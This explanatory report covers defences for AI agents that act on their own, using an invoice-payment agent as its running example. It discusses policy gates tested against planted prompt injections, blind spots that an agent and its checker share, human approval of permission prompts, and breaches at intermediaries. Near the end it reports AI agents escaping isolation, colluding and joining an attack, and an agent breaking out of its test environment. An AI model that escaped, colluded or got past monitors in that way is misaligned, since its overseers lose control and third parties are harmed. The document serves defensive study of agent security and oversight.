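Language models now do much of the work of turning a company's written policy into rules. *NOMOS* (2026) warns that a gate without judgment will enforce a faulty rule exactly as written. FORGE's designers therefore check that every written requirement has a rule and that every rule has a basis in the policy, but neither check guarantees that the translation is right.

The mistakes can be subtle. One of JevAct's early rules for a phone company treated the step "turn on roaming" as settled if the customer wasn't travelling, but it also treated the step as settled when nobody had asked about travel. JevAct's designers changed the compiler's instructions so that asking about travel became a separate step.

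Even a correct translation of policy into rules can allow a call that fails the task. In JevAct's analysis of 101 incorrect calls, 42 passed every compiled question, because the questions covered the company's policy and the errors were about what the customer had asked for. Similarly, the manufacturer's rules would allow a €4,800 payment to the wrong supplier if the account was the correct one for that supplier.

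### Approving one exact action

An approval is useful only if it applies to the action that takes place. PACE does for tool calls roughly what dynamic linking does for bank payments. It freezes each proposed call, storing the arguments or a reference to a particular version of a file. All later checks use this frozen copy, which the agent can't change. If PACE can't copy a resource or identify its version, it refuses the call. Without this rule, the bookkeeper could approve an email with a harmless attachment and the agent could replace the file before sending it.

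PACE also derives the agent's authority from the user's request alone and limits it by purpose, amount and expiry. Text that the model writes can't create or widen this authority.

The facts behind a call can change even after the call is frozen. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways this happens: other people edit the same record, copies of a database lag behind, or a response gets lost after the action has gone through. In the last case, an agent that sees no confirmation may pay the invoice again.

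One remedy is to compare version numbers and refuse the write if the record has changed at all. This catches a payment that a colleague has made by hand, but it also stops the agent if the colleague only corrected the supplier's phone number. Zheng and colleagues describe a more precise check, made at the moment of the write, that tests only the facts that matter. For an invoice, the check might confirm that it is unpaid and that the account still matches the register. But the manufacturer has to list the right facts, which a version check doesn't require.

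### What the tests found

Most of these systems' designers test them on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks in which some emails and web pages contain planted instructions. AgentDyn is a harder benchmark where the agent often has to learn what to do next from the material it reads. Palumbo and colleagues ran the FORGE tests in the table with GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues ran the other tests with DeepSeek-v4-pro, including those of their own adaptation of CaMeL. The arrows show how the results changed when the researchers added the gate.

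| Gate | Benchmark | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORGE, checking each argument's source | AgentDojo | 14.1% → 0.9% | 83.7% → 62.5% |
| FORGE, blocking consequential calls after untrusted text | AgentDojo | 14.1% → 0.6% | 83.7% → 33.2% |
| ActGov | AgentDojo | 6.1% → 0% | 87.8% → 75.5% |
| CaMeL | AgentDojo | 6.1% → 0% | 87.8% → 20.4% |
| ActGov | AgentDyn | 8.6% → 0.7% | 76.7% → 60.0% |
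| CaMeL | AgentDyn | 8.6% → 0% | 76.7% → 0% |

All the gates stopped nearly every attack, so they differ mainly in how much work the agents could still do. For example, the stricter FORGE policy would block payment of any invoice once the agent had read it, because an invoice is outside text. The other policy allows the payment if the user asked for it and the account number has an acceptable source. The 0.9% attack success rate slightly overstates the danger, because AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful when the agent only attempts the call. Excluding attempts that FORGE blocked leaves 0.2%, and those cases involve the agent's final message to the user, which FORGE didn't check.

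CaMeL's zero on AgentDyn probably reflects its basic design. If the bookkeeper says "Do what Keller's email asks", the planning model can't write the plan without reading the email. But how much CaMeL reduces the completion of ordinary tasks is uncertain. In 2025, Tallam and Miller reported that it completed 67% of AgentDojo tasks. Nikolaou and colleagues, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, found that it completed 49 of 97 AgentDojo tasks, while CaMeLoT completed 51. Zhang and colleagues got between 18% and 31% with four models. Differences in models, policies and setup could explain much of this gap, and researchers have little reason to tune a competitor's system as carefully as their own. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the reduction in task completion with multi-CaMeL tends to shrink as models become more capable.

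ActGov's results also need some caution. Zhang and colleagues developed its policies on half of each benchmark's attack cases, with human review, and tested them on the other half. When they used the AgentDojo policies on AgentDyn, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 10% of its tasks instead of 60%. A company that gives its invoice agent a new kind of work should therefore expect many refusals until it updates the policy.

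VeriGuard reports results for four models on another benchmark, Agent Security Bench. Without a defence, attacks succeeded between 50% and 64% of the time, depending on the model. None succeeded with VeriGuard, but none succeeded either when a language model was simply asked whether each action broke the policy. So this benchmark provides no evidence that proving the policy stops more attacks. Agents did complete more tasks under attack with VeriGuard than with the language model's check, at 63% against 40% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 85% against 68% for Claude Sonnet 4.

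A gate's response to a violation also affects how many attacks succeed and how many tasks the agent completes. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, ending the task at the first violation stopped every attack, but the agent completed no tasks. Warning the agent and letting it revise its plan preserved 62% of tasks but let 12% of attacks through. Warning the agent and blocking the suspicious tool call stopped every attack and preserved 63% of tasks.

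PACE had the smallest reported drop in task completion, at most three percentage points across eight benchmarks and three model families. In the same tests, it had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14. Li and colleagues also let an attacker adapt to the defence, and all 30 attempts failed. That is encouraging, but an attack with a 5% success rate would still have about a one-in-five chance of failing 30 times in a row.

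A gate can even help with ordinary work when following rules is part of the job. In simulated airline customer service, FORGE raised the task completion rate from 74.7% to 81.5%, because an agent that learned why a tool call had failed could often correct it. With JevAct, the share of phone support tasks that agents solved in all three attempts rose by an average of 17 percentage points, but this gain disappeared when a different model played the customer.

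### The price of refusals

The checks themselves are fast, but extra attempts after a refusal can take much longer. FORGE's median decision took less than a millisecond with 32 agents running at once, but the average run on AgentDojo rose from 5.9 seconds to 7.7, and to 10.2 with the stricter policy. Xi's bridge added less than 0.2% to the total time. JevAct's small model cost at most $0.0017 per task. CaMeL may be slower because it calls a second model to read outside text. Tallam and Miller estimate that reading ten emails this way could take more than ten seconds.

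For the manufacturer, the unfinished tasks probably matter more than the delay. Suppose it handles 10,000 invoices, ten of them fraudulent, and ActGov's AgentDojo results apply. Without the gate, about 6% of the frauds would succeed, for an expected loss of roughly €2,900. With the gate, the agent would leave about 1,230 more invoices unpaid. At five minutes each, a person would need about 100 hours to deal with them, which would cost more than the gate saved.

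The comparison changes if frauds are larger or more common, or if fraudsters write more effective attacks than those in the benchmark. A narrow rule also costs much less than a general policy. Checking account numbers against the register would delay only payments to new or changed accounts, and someone at the manufacturer should look at those payments anyway.

### What the guarantees cover

The systems' guarantees differ in scope, and each depends on conditions that the proof itself doesn't establish.

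| System | Guarantee | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| FORGE | A call that the policy denies never runs | FORGE intercepts every relevant call, and its record of events is accurate |
| CaMeL | Outside text can't add steps to one agent's plan | The user's request is trustworthy, and the interpreter works correctly |
| CaMeLoT | Every path through the modelled plan obeys the rules | The model matches what the plan really does |
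| ActGov | No combination of records breaks the listed safety conditions | The records describe the real call correctly |
| VeriGuard | The policy function meets its formal conditions | The conditions express what the user wants, and the language model extracts the right arguments |
| PACE, certified version | The final call has the user's authority, and the gate has cut any unsafe path from untrusted or secret data that it represents | The tool descriptions cover the real effects, and nothing changes the call after the last check |

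PACE's proof doesn't cover the version that gave Li and colleagues their good benchmark results. That version can restore a call that one of its two checks has blocked if the other finds that the user authorised it. It can also repair a call and run it without rechecking it. Restoring or repairing calls in these ways can break the conditions of the proof. Xi claims no formal guarantee for persona–execution separation, and JevAct's designers note that their model's probabilities may be wrong.

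## Whether a second party catches the first one's errors

A fixed rule can compare an account number with a register, but it can't establish whether a supplier has really moved to a new bank. For questions like that, companies add a second judge, such as another language model, an employee or a different firm. Its value depends on how accurate it is and on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first.

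### A model of two checks

Suppose the manufacturer's agent handles 10,000 payments and gets a share *p* of them wrong. A checker then reviews every payment. A share *c* of the errors falls in a shared blind spot, meaning that the agent and the checker both miss them for the same reason, for example because both trust the same forged email. The checker misses all of those errors and a share *m* of the others:

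share of errors missed = c + (1 − c) × m

If *p* is 2%, the agent makes 200 errors. The table is for a hypothetical checker that misses 10% of the errors outside the blind spot and raises a false alarm on 1% of the 9,800 correct payments.

| | No shared blind spot (c = 0) | Large shared blind spot (c = 40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the checker catches | 180 | 108 |
| Errors that pass | 20 | 92 |
| False alarms | 98 | 98 |
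| Payments a person has to review | 278 | 206 |

Making the checker more accurate outside its blind spot does little to reduce the number of errors it misses. In the second column, if the checker missed 1% of the errors outside its blind spot instead of 10%, 81 errors would still get through. Adding another checker with the same blind spot would have the same result. Halving the blind spot would reduce the number to 56.

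A blind spot also reduces the number of alarms from 278 to 206, so a manager at the manufacturer who counts alarms could conclude that the agent had improved. If the agent really did improve, and made only 20 errors in 10,000 payments, a checker with no blind spot would catch 18 of them and still raise about 100 false alarms. About 85% of the alarms would then be false, and the reviewer might get used to dismissing them all.

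The 40% is only an illustration, and the true figure surely varies with the kind of error. Researchers have measured something close to it for language models.

### Shared mistakes among language models

Much of the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, because it's easy to see whether two models pick the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used results from two public leaderboards. On Helm, which had 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

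Random choice is a weak baseline for judging how alike two models are, because almost all models are prone to some of the same wrong answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares each pair of models with how other models answer the same question, which better shows whether the two are unusually alike. For oversight, it matters less whether an error is particular to two models or common to all of them, because an error common to all will get past whichever model does the checking.

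The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not a value of *c*. Suppose a checker answers each question itself and objects whenever its answer differs from the agent's. If the checker is also wrong on half of the questions the agent gets wrong, and 60% of those wrong answers match the agent's, it will miss 30% of the agent's errors.

Choosing a checker from another company helps somewhat. Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different companies, by about seven percentage points on HuggingFace and two on Helm. But more accurate models shared more mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

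A simulation in the same paper shows how these overlaps accumulate. Employers used language models to rank applicants for the same job, and each interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers had ranked people independently, only about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none, so the 20 decisions gave an overlooked applicant far fewer than 20 independent chances.

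Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied models as judges of other models. They first needed a measure of similarity that wouldn't count two good models as alike merely because both were usually right:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, two models that each get 90% of four-option questions right would agree on about 81% of the questions if their mistakes were unrelated, and their similarity score would be zero. If they agree on 90%, the score is just under 0.5. The full measure also accounts for how confident each model is in each option.

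Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers by 39 models to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Part of this reflects real quality, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after they controlled for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a smaller Qwen model correct 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%. On the multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

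Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that mistakes became more alike as accuracy rose, even between developers. The most accurate candidates for a checker are therefore also the most likely to make the same mistakes as a capable agent. They note that their results are correlations and that they had to measure similarity on multiple-choice questions. Checking an answer can also be easier than producing one, so a model might notice an error it would have made itself.

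Two papers from 2026 find the same pattern in other kinds of task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The errors of any two models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 between people. The comparison with people is loose because the human figures come from earlier research and because a surprising event makes most forecasters wrong in the same direction. Still, asking all three models gave little more information than asking one.

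*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. Errors correlated at 0.83 on average between pairs of models, or at about 0.65 when a few extreme questions counted for less. Repeated answers from a single model varied independently around that model's average, so pooling them removes the random part of the error but leaves the part they share. Models from the same family did not make detectably more similar errors than models from different families. This differs from what Kim and colleagues found about companies, and it is another reason not to treat a different brand as proof that two models err independently.

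### Double-checking by people

Hospitals have used second checks for decades, because a wrong dose can kill and a nurse can't take it back. The evidence that these checks work is thin. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) describes a study in which observers watched 298 nurses in a paediatric hospital give 5,140 doses. The rules required a second nurse to check 3,563 of the doses, and one did so for more than 93% of them. But only 36 checks, or 1%, were independent. In the rest, one nurse shared information that could influence the other, such as the name of the drug.

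When a double-check was required, doses that got one had about as many errors as doses where nurses skipped it or left it incomplete. After adjustment, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a check, but the margin of uncertainty ran from 35% lower to 21% higher, so a modest benefit is possible. Only 36 of the checks were independent, too few to show whether independence helps. When the check was optional and nurses chose to do it, the odds of an error were 29% lower. Nurses may have asked for help when they were unsure, which is when a second opinion is most useful.

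*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the second nurse work from the original order and look at the first nurse's check only after finishing their own. Similarly, the manufacturer's bookkeeper can make her own check by looking up the supplier in the register before she sees the agent's number. If she instead compares the account number with the agent's summary, she is repeating the agent's check.

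A signature doesn't show which kind of check took place. Zhao and colleagues describe a US rehabilitation hospital where documented double-checks of insulin rose from 35% to 72% after staff introduced stickers for the second nurse to sign. The figures measure signing, and a nurse can sign without looking closely. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that a double-check could still have stopped. All 29 reached the simulated patient, and in 14 cases the nurses had checked the incorrect step together and missed the mistake.

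A simulation trial published in 2026 tested independent checks directly by planting errors in medicines that 82 nurses had to give. Nurses working alone caught 66% of the errors, and pairs who checked independently caught 78%. If each nurse in a pair had been as careful as a nurse alone, and their misses had been unrelated, the pairs would have caught about 89%, roughly doubling the improvement over nurses working alone.

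Part of the gap is due to effort. *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, an article in Hospital + Healthcare by the trial's researchers, reports that nurses were 10% less likely to detect planted errors when checking in pairs than when checking alone. It attributes this to social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group. A closely related problem is diffusion of responsibility, where each person feels less responsible because someone else is responsible too. Independent checks didn't help nurses with less than five years' experience. Zhao and colleagues add that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's work.

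The same thing can happen between firms. The bookkeeper may approve a doubtful payment because the bank has fraud software, while the bank relies on her approval. Clear liability helps because each party then knows which errors it will have to pay for.

### When both checkers want the same thing

A second signature is also a common defence against corruption, where the danger is that the two people agree. Many organisations have a "four-eyes" rule, which requires at least two people to take part in a decision. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested the rule in a game with real participants and three steps:

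1. A client offers an official a bribe of up to 12 units. The official receives three times the amount.
2. The official accepts or rejects the bribe.
3. An official who accepts can then do the client a favour, which is worth 16 units to the client, costs the official 4 and costs the public 24.

In some versions, two officials decided together. If they still disagreed after a second vote and a minute of messaging, the honest choice won, so either of them could block the favour. This should have reduced corruption, because if each official would do the favour half the time and they decided independently, both would agree only a quarter of the time.

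Corruption instead became more frequent when officials decided in pairs. Their messages suggest that arguments about profit displaced arguments about the harm to others, and that pairs were better than individuals at keeping a profitable arrangement going over the ten rounds. The experiment was a harsh test of the rule in one respect, because officials could not be caught and paid a fixed cost in place of that risk. Other experiments applied the rule to bribers, so that two people had to agree to offer a bribe. This had no effect in a single round but reduced bribes when the game was repeated.

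Schikora's officials had the same information and the same stake in the bribe, and they could talk to each other. In *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, Laffont and Martimort (1999) study a different arrangement, in which several regulators divide the tasks and the means of monitoring a firm. They assume that regulators are self-interested and might make a corrupt deal with the firm, and show that dividing the work can leave each regulator with less power to abuse. Competition between the regulators also makes it easier to design rules under which a corrupt deal isn't worthwhile. The result assumes that the regulators make offers the firm would accept whatever its private characteristics, such as its true costs.

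Two checkers can also work at different times. Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010), in *The Public Management of Risk*, compare one authority that monitors a risky firm throughout with two authorities, one for before an accident and one for after. Separate authorities make an investigation after the accident more likely and help prevent the firm from capturing its supervisors. An authority that approved the firm's safety measures has a reason to avoid investigating closely why they failed.

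For the manufacturer, this suggests that the person who approves the agent's payments shouldn't also audit them. It also suggests that a second approver from the same department may not catch the first one's errors. If both have a target for paying invoices on time, they may talk each other into approving a doubtful one, even if nobody bribes them.

### Human approval of an agent's actions

When an AI agent asks a person for permission, that person is the second checker, so the weaknesses of double-checking apply. Anthropic earlier reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the rate was 97% by August 2026.

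The approval rate alone can't show whether people are careless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment. It hired 1,053 testers who knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no real effect. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the prompt came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other prompts.

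Anthropic gave the same commands to the language model that now reviews actions in Claude Code's "auto mode", and the model blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the model missed, so adding their review to the model's would have reduced the number of missed commands only to 110. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to the model's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116.

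These results favor a product that Anthropic was making the default. The testers also had no code of their own to protect, so they may have read less carefully than someone responsible for a company's payments would. However, the drop during a session is consistent with what the hospital researchers report about routine checks, and a similar drop seems likely in real work, which involves many more prompts.

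The 89% is also weak evidence about blind spots that the software shares with the agent, because the agent didn't produce the dangerous commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a more relevant test of an earlier version, using 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The software missed 17% of them and mistakenly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the software identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. A request to "clean up the PR", for instance, doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history. When the agent and the software misread a request in the same way, they share a blind spot.

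### Blanket approvals

People who tire of permission prompts often turn them off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves some shell commands automatically. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed any command that starts a general programming language such as Python. A Python program can delete files or send data just as a shell command can, so the second kind of rule is less narrow than it looks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.

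A blanket approval removes oversight because the person decides before there is anything to judge. Standing permission for payments has the same weakness in principle, but its limits restrict the possible loss to what the principal has accepted. A rule such as "Allow any Python program" has no such limits. Auto mode ignores broad rules like this so that its checker still reviews the commands, but the rules apply again when the user leaves auto mode.

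Asking users fewer, more meaningful questions may work better. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, but 3% of its requests to take a single action. Some of the rejected plans were surely turned down as a matter of taste, such as a preference for another way to write the code, but people evidently read plans, which arrive less often and explain what the agent is trying to do.

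### What a reviewer needs to see

A reviewer can judge a payment only with evidence that the agent didn't write. For the €4,800 invoice, the bookkeeper would need to see:

- the exact amount and account number that the bank will receive;
- the supplier's account number in the register and the date of the last payment to it;
- the original message that contains the new number, with the sender's full address;
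- a phone number for the supplier from before the change.

With only the first item, she can confirm what the agent proposes to do but can't tell whether it's right. The second shows that the account has changed, and the fourth lets her find out why. Her approval also has to apply to this exact payment, as approval does with PACE's frozen calls.

The nurses' double-checks took 6.4 minutes on average. At that rate, reviewing all 10,000 payments this way would take more than 1,000 hours, while reviewing only the 278 that the checker flags would take about 30. The manufacturer can probably spare 30 hours for careful review, and a reviewer with a few cases a day is less likely to approve them by reflex, as Citigroup's trader did when faced with hundreds of warnings.

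### Different information, methods and incentives

In the invoice fraud, the most useful way for the second party to be independent is to use different information from the agent. Suppose that 60 of the 80 errors in the shared blind spot are account numbers that the agent took from forged emails. Checking the account numbers against the supplier register would catch all 60, provided nobody had changed the register, and would cut the number of errors that pass from 92 to 32. A second language model that read the same emails would let 81 pass.

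Withholding information from the checker can help too. Auto mode's checker receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the documents it read. A forged email or a plausible excuse from the agent therefore can't persuade it. Anthropic accepts that the checker also can't trace where the agent got a detail such as a job number. In a payment system, a checker like this would still need the register, because it couldn't recognize a false account number from the number alone.

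Using different methods helps less reliably. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) tests a mild form of this, in which language models describe what a program should do in two different formal languages. On one benchmark, when both descriptions were wrong, they were wrong in the same way 21.9% of the time, compared with 25.2% when both used the same language. On another benchmark, using different languages lowered the rate from 10.1% to 5.7%. Replacing a language model's judgment with ordinary code, such as a comparison with the supplier register, is a larger change of method.

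Giving the checker different incentives from the first party matters most when the checker could find the error but would prefer not to, whether to meet a sales target, protect a colleague or avoid the work. Incentives can't give the checker information it lacks, however, so a bank that had to refund every payment to a wrong account would have to ask its customers for more evidence or refuse more of their payments.

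## New attack routes, and when they outweigh the checks

A separate executor has to receive the agent's instructions and verify that the agent sent them. An agent that holds the bank login itself doesn't need to do either. Attackers can target every part that connects the two systems, so the checks on the agent's decisions are worthwhile only if they prevent larger losses than attacks on those parts cause.

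### What the split adds

The table lists six targets, with the manufacturer's payment agent as the decider and a payment service as the executor.

| Target | What goes wrong | What the manufacturer loses | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message channel | Someone alters an instruction on its way, or sends a copy of it again | Integrity, because the executor acts on something the agent didn't send | A signature on each instruction, and a number that the executor accepts only once |
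| Access token | A thief uses the agent's token to send instructions | Exclusive control of the account | A short lifetime and few permissions |
| Decider's identity | An impostor persuades the executor that it is the agent | Authenticity, because the executor no longer knows whose instructions it follows | A secret key that never leaves the agent's system |
| Executor's interface | A flaw lets outsiders use functions or read data without permission | Confidentiality, and sometimes control of the executor | Fewer functions, quick repairs and credentials stored elsewhere |
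| Policy store | Someone changes a limit or a supplier's account number | Integrity of the check, because the gate enforces a false rule | A second person's approval and a delay before changes take effect |
| Intermediary with many customers | One break-in exposes all the customers | Separation from other customers' problems | Separate keys for each customer, and limits that the intermediary can't change |

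Engineers know how to protect a message in transit, as dynamic linking does for a payment's amount and payee, so attackers have more reason to target the two ends of the channel. Many agents connect to other software through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in which a program called an MCP server receives the agent's tool calls and carries them out. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) describes a flaw in the standard's official Python software that could let a malicious server steal login credentials. The developers have released a fix, but it protects only those who install it.

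In practice, stealing the token is often enough to impersonate the decider. If the executor recognises the agent only by its token, anyone with a copy can pose as the agent. PSD2 makes this harder, because a thief who copies a customer's token also needs the key that the payment firm uses to identify itself to the bank.

An executor can be malicious as well as flawed. Techzine's *Malware in MCP server reveals fundamental security problem* reports that postmark-mcp, an email tool with 1,500 downloads a week, secretly sent a copy of every email to an outside server. A gate that checked the agent's tool calls would not have caught this, because the agent requested an ordinary email and the executor added the copy. Trend Micro's *Cloud ist das neue Schlachtfeld für MCP-Sicherheit* reports that the number of exposed MCP servers nearly tripled within a few months. Trend Micro sells security products,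 and an exposed server isn't necessarily compromised, but the count shows how quickly this target is growing.

The checks create a new target, the policy store. A fraudster who changes a supplier's bank details in the supplier register can divert every later payment meant for that supplier, and the gate will approve them all. But suppliers rarely change banks, so a person can check each change properly. The EU will similarly protect spending limits by delaying increases for four hours.

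### The executor as a confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. In the invoice fraud, the fraudster can't access the manufacturer's bank account, but the payment service can. The misled agent's instruction is in the right format, carries a valid token and is within the €5,000 limit, so the service carries it out correctly and the fraudster benefits from the service's access.

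The payment service has not malfunctioned. It confirmed that the agent had the authority to order the payment, but it didn't check where the account number came from. The split can make this worse if the staff who run each system assume that the other system has checked the number.

Australia's plans for action initiation included a rule that encourages this assumption. KPMG's *Privacy Impact Assessment on the introduction of Action Initiation* (2022), written for the Australian Treasury, describes a policy under which the bank treats an accredited firm's instruction as if it came from the customer. A bank that follows this policy too literally ignores the fact that a customer typing an account number makes different kinds of mistakes from an agent copying one from an email.

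A flaw in Contentful's MCP server shows the same problem with a different kind of authority. Contentful makes software for managing website content, and the server holds an access token for the customer's account. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Contentful/Mcp-Tools package* (2026), two of the server's tools let the language model choose the address to which they sent requests, and each request included the token. Anyone who could influence the model's choice could therefore make the server send them its token. Keeping the token away from the agent wasn't enough to protect it, so the executor also has to decide for itself where its credentials may go.

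The general remedy is for the executor to take sensitive details from its own records, as with the instruction "pay invoice 1047". But a forged email can still make the agent pay at the wrong time or pay an invoice it should have questioned.

### Which losses to count against the split

The invoice fraud could also happen without a split, since the same email could mislead a single program that holds the bank login. Prompt injection, false invoices and the agent's own errors exist in either arrangement, so they aren't drawbacks of separation. The benefit of the split is that a gate may reduce these risks.

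Credential theft is harder to classify because the split both removes and adds risk. Without the split, a single program holds the bank password, which probably gives access to everything in the account. With it, the executor holds the password and the agent holds a token. If the token allows only small payments to listed suppliers, a theft from the agent would do the manufacturer less harm than before. But the manufacturer now has two places to protect, and it controls only one of them if the executor belongs to a payment firm. The risk to count against the split is therefore the risk it adds minus the risk it removes.

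Other losses are possible only because of the split. An attacker can alter messages between the two systems, and a break-in at a payment firm can harm a manufacturer that uses it. Dividing work between several agents also creates a new way for planted text to spread, as in the experiment where one agent's summary became another agent's trusted instruction.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

The largest well-documented example is the theft of access tokens from Drift in August 2025. Drift is an AI chatbot for company websites, owned by the sales software firm Salesloft. Many customers used OAuth tokens to connect it to Salesforce, where they keep their sales and support records. These tokens let one program use an account at another company without the password. Drift could then send requests, and Salesforce would carry them out.

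The intruders started with the supplier. They had access to Salesloft's account on the code-hosting site GitHub between March and June, according to an investigation by the security firm Mandiant, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*. They later got into Drift's cloud systems and took the customers' tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, a Google report by Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), dates the thefts of customer data to between 8 and 18 August. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

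Google found that the theft involved no vulnerability in Salesforce's core platform. Salesforce answered requests that carried valid tokens, so its position was much like that of the payment service in the invoice fraud. The difference is that the intruders didn't mislead Drift's AI. They used Drift's tokens to send their own requests, and could have done the same if Drift had been a simple contact form. The case is therefore evidence about the danger of delegating access, but provides little evidence about language models.

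Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, published an account of its own losses. The intruders entered its Salesforce account on 12 August and spent several days studying it. On 17 August they copied the text of its customer support cases in just over three minutes. They then deleted the record of the copying job, but Cloudflare reconstructed what happened from other logs.

Customers had sometimes pasted passwords and keys into their support requests, so one theft could have led to others. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text, replaced them all, and found no sign that anyone had misused them. Larsen and colleagues think collecting credentials was the main aim of the campaign.

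The response shows a weakness of separating the parties. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens. Salesloft's notice that day asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but, according to Krebs on Security (2025), didn't tell them that tokens had already been stolen. On 23 August, Cloudflare learned that the theft affected it. On 28 August, Google reported that the thieves had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and had used them on 9 August to read a very small number of accounts. A company that runs both systems can cut the connection as soon as it notices a problem. Here, the party that noticed had to warn the parties whose data was at risk, and the first warning didn't mention the theft.

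### Mittwald and other cases in 2026

The web host Mittwald, which many German agencies use, offered an MCP server so that customers could manage their websites through an AI assistant. On 27 October 2026, an attacker exploited a flaw in it and read the session tokens of customers who used the server. Mittwald noticed on 4 November and shut the server down. *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attacker had compromised 56 customer projects by then.

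According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Mittwald*, each token gave access to every project its user could reach. An agency that had connected an assistant to work on one client's website could therefore have exposed all its clients. Mittwald revoked every token and blocked customers' other access keys as a precaution. It found no sign that anyone had published customer data.

This case shows a drawback of the split more clearly than the Drift theft does. Mittwald's customers could already manage their websites through its control panel or with typed commands, and the MCP server added a way to do so through AI assistants. As far as Mittwald knows, the theft affected only customers who had used the server. In mid-November the company still had the server offline and was directing customers to its command-line tool.

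Martin notes that the flaw could have been in Mittwald's own code or in the open-source MCP software. The second would be more worrying because other companies use the same software. Mittwald's director believes the attacker used AI, because some steps in the logs were only seconds apart. Ordinary scripts can work that fast too, so the timing isn't strong evidence.

Several intermediaries had similar problems that autumn. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) reports that hackers had been collecting access tokens for AI services. *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that 1.4% of OpenCode users had keys at risk.

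Two other cases show how large such losses can be, although they concern shared suppliers in general rather than AI agents. The hosting platform Zeabur closed after two breaches. Attackers had read data from 321,810 accounts and 3.2 million environment variables, settings where programs often keep their passwords (Löw, 2026, *Zeabur stellt Betrieb nach zwei Datenlecks ein*). In the other case, attackers used keys stolen from the software supplier Teamupdraft to install hidden access on WordPress websites. *Gestohlene Schlüssel gefährden bis zu 400'000 Wordpress-Seiten* (Netzwoche, 2026) gives 400,000 as the maximum number of sites affected, but nobody knows how many the attackers compromised.

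The separation between systems can also be weaker than their owner believes. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an investigation for the evaluation organisation METR. WorkOS, which handles logins for other companies, traced unauthorised access to one of its internal tools to a security researcher's AI agent that had escaped its test environment (*Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident*, 2026).

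### What Australia's privacy assessment foresaw

Regulators can look for such routes before a scheme starts. KPMG examined Australia's action initiation two years before Parliament passed the law, and several of the risks in its summary concern security:

- If a bank fails to authenticate the customer properly, a malicious person could get the customer's data through the scheme.
- Some small providers might fall under neither the scheme's security rule nor the one in general privacy law.
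- Customers might authorise actions without reading what they are agreeing to.
- Providers might ask for data that the action doesn't require, and the firms that send instructions might keep data after they no longer need it.

Collecting less data and deleting it sooner reduces how much a thief can copy in a breach. KPMG recommended limiting what providers can request and setting clearer rules on deletion. In response to concerns about consent, the Treasury proposed that firms obtain a valid request for each action, and the final law forbids instructions without one.

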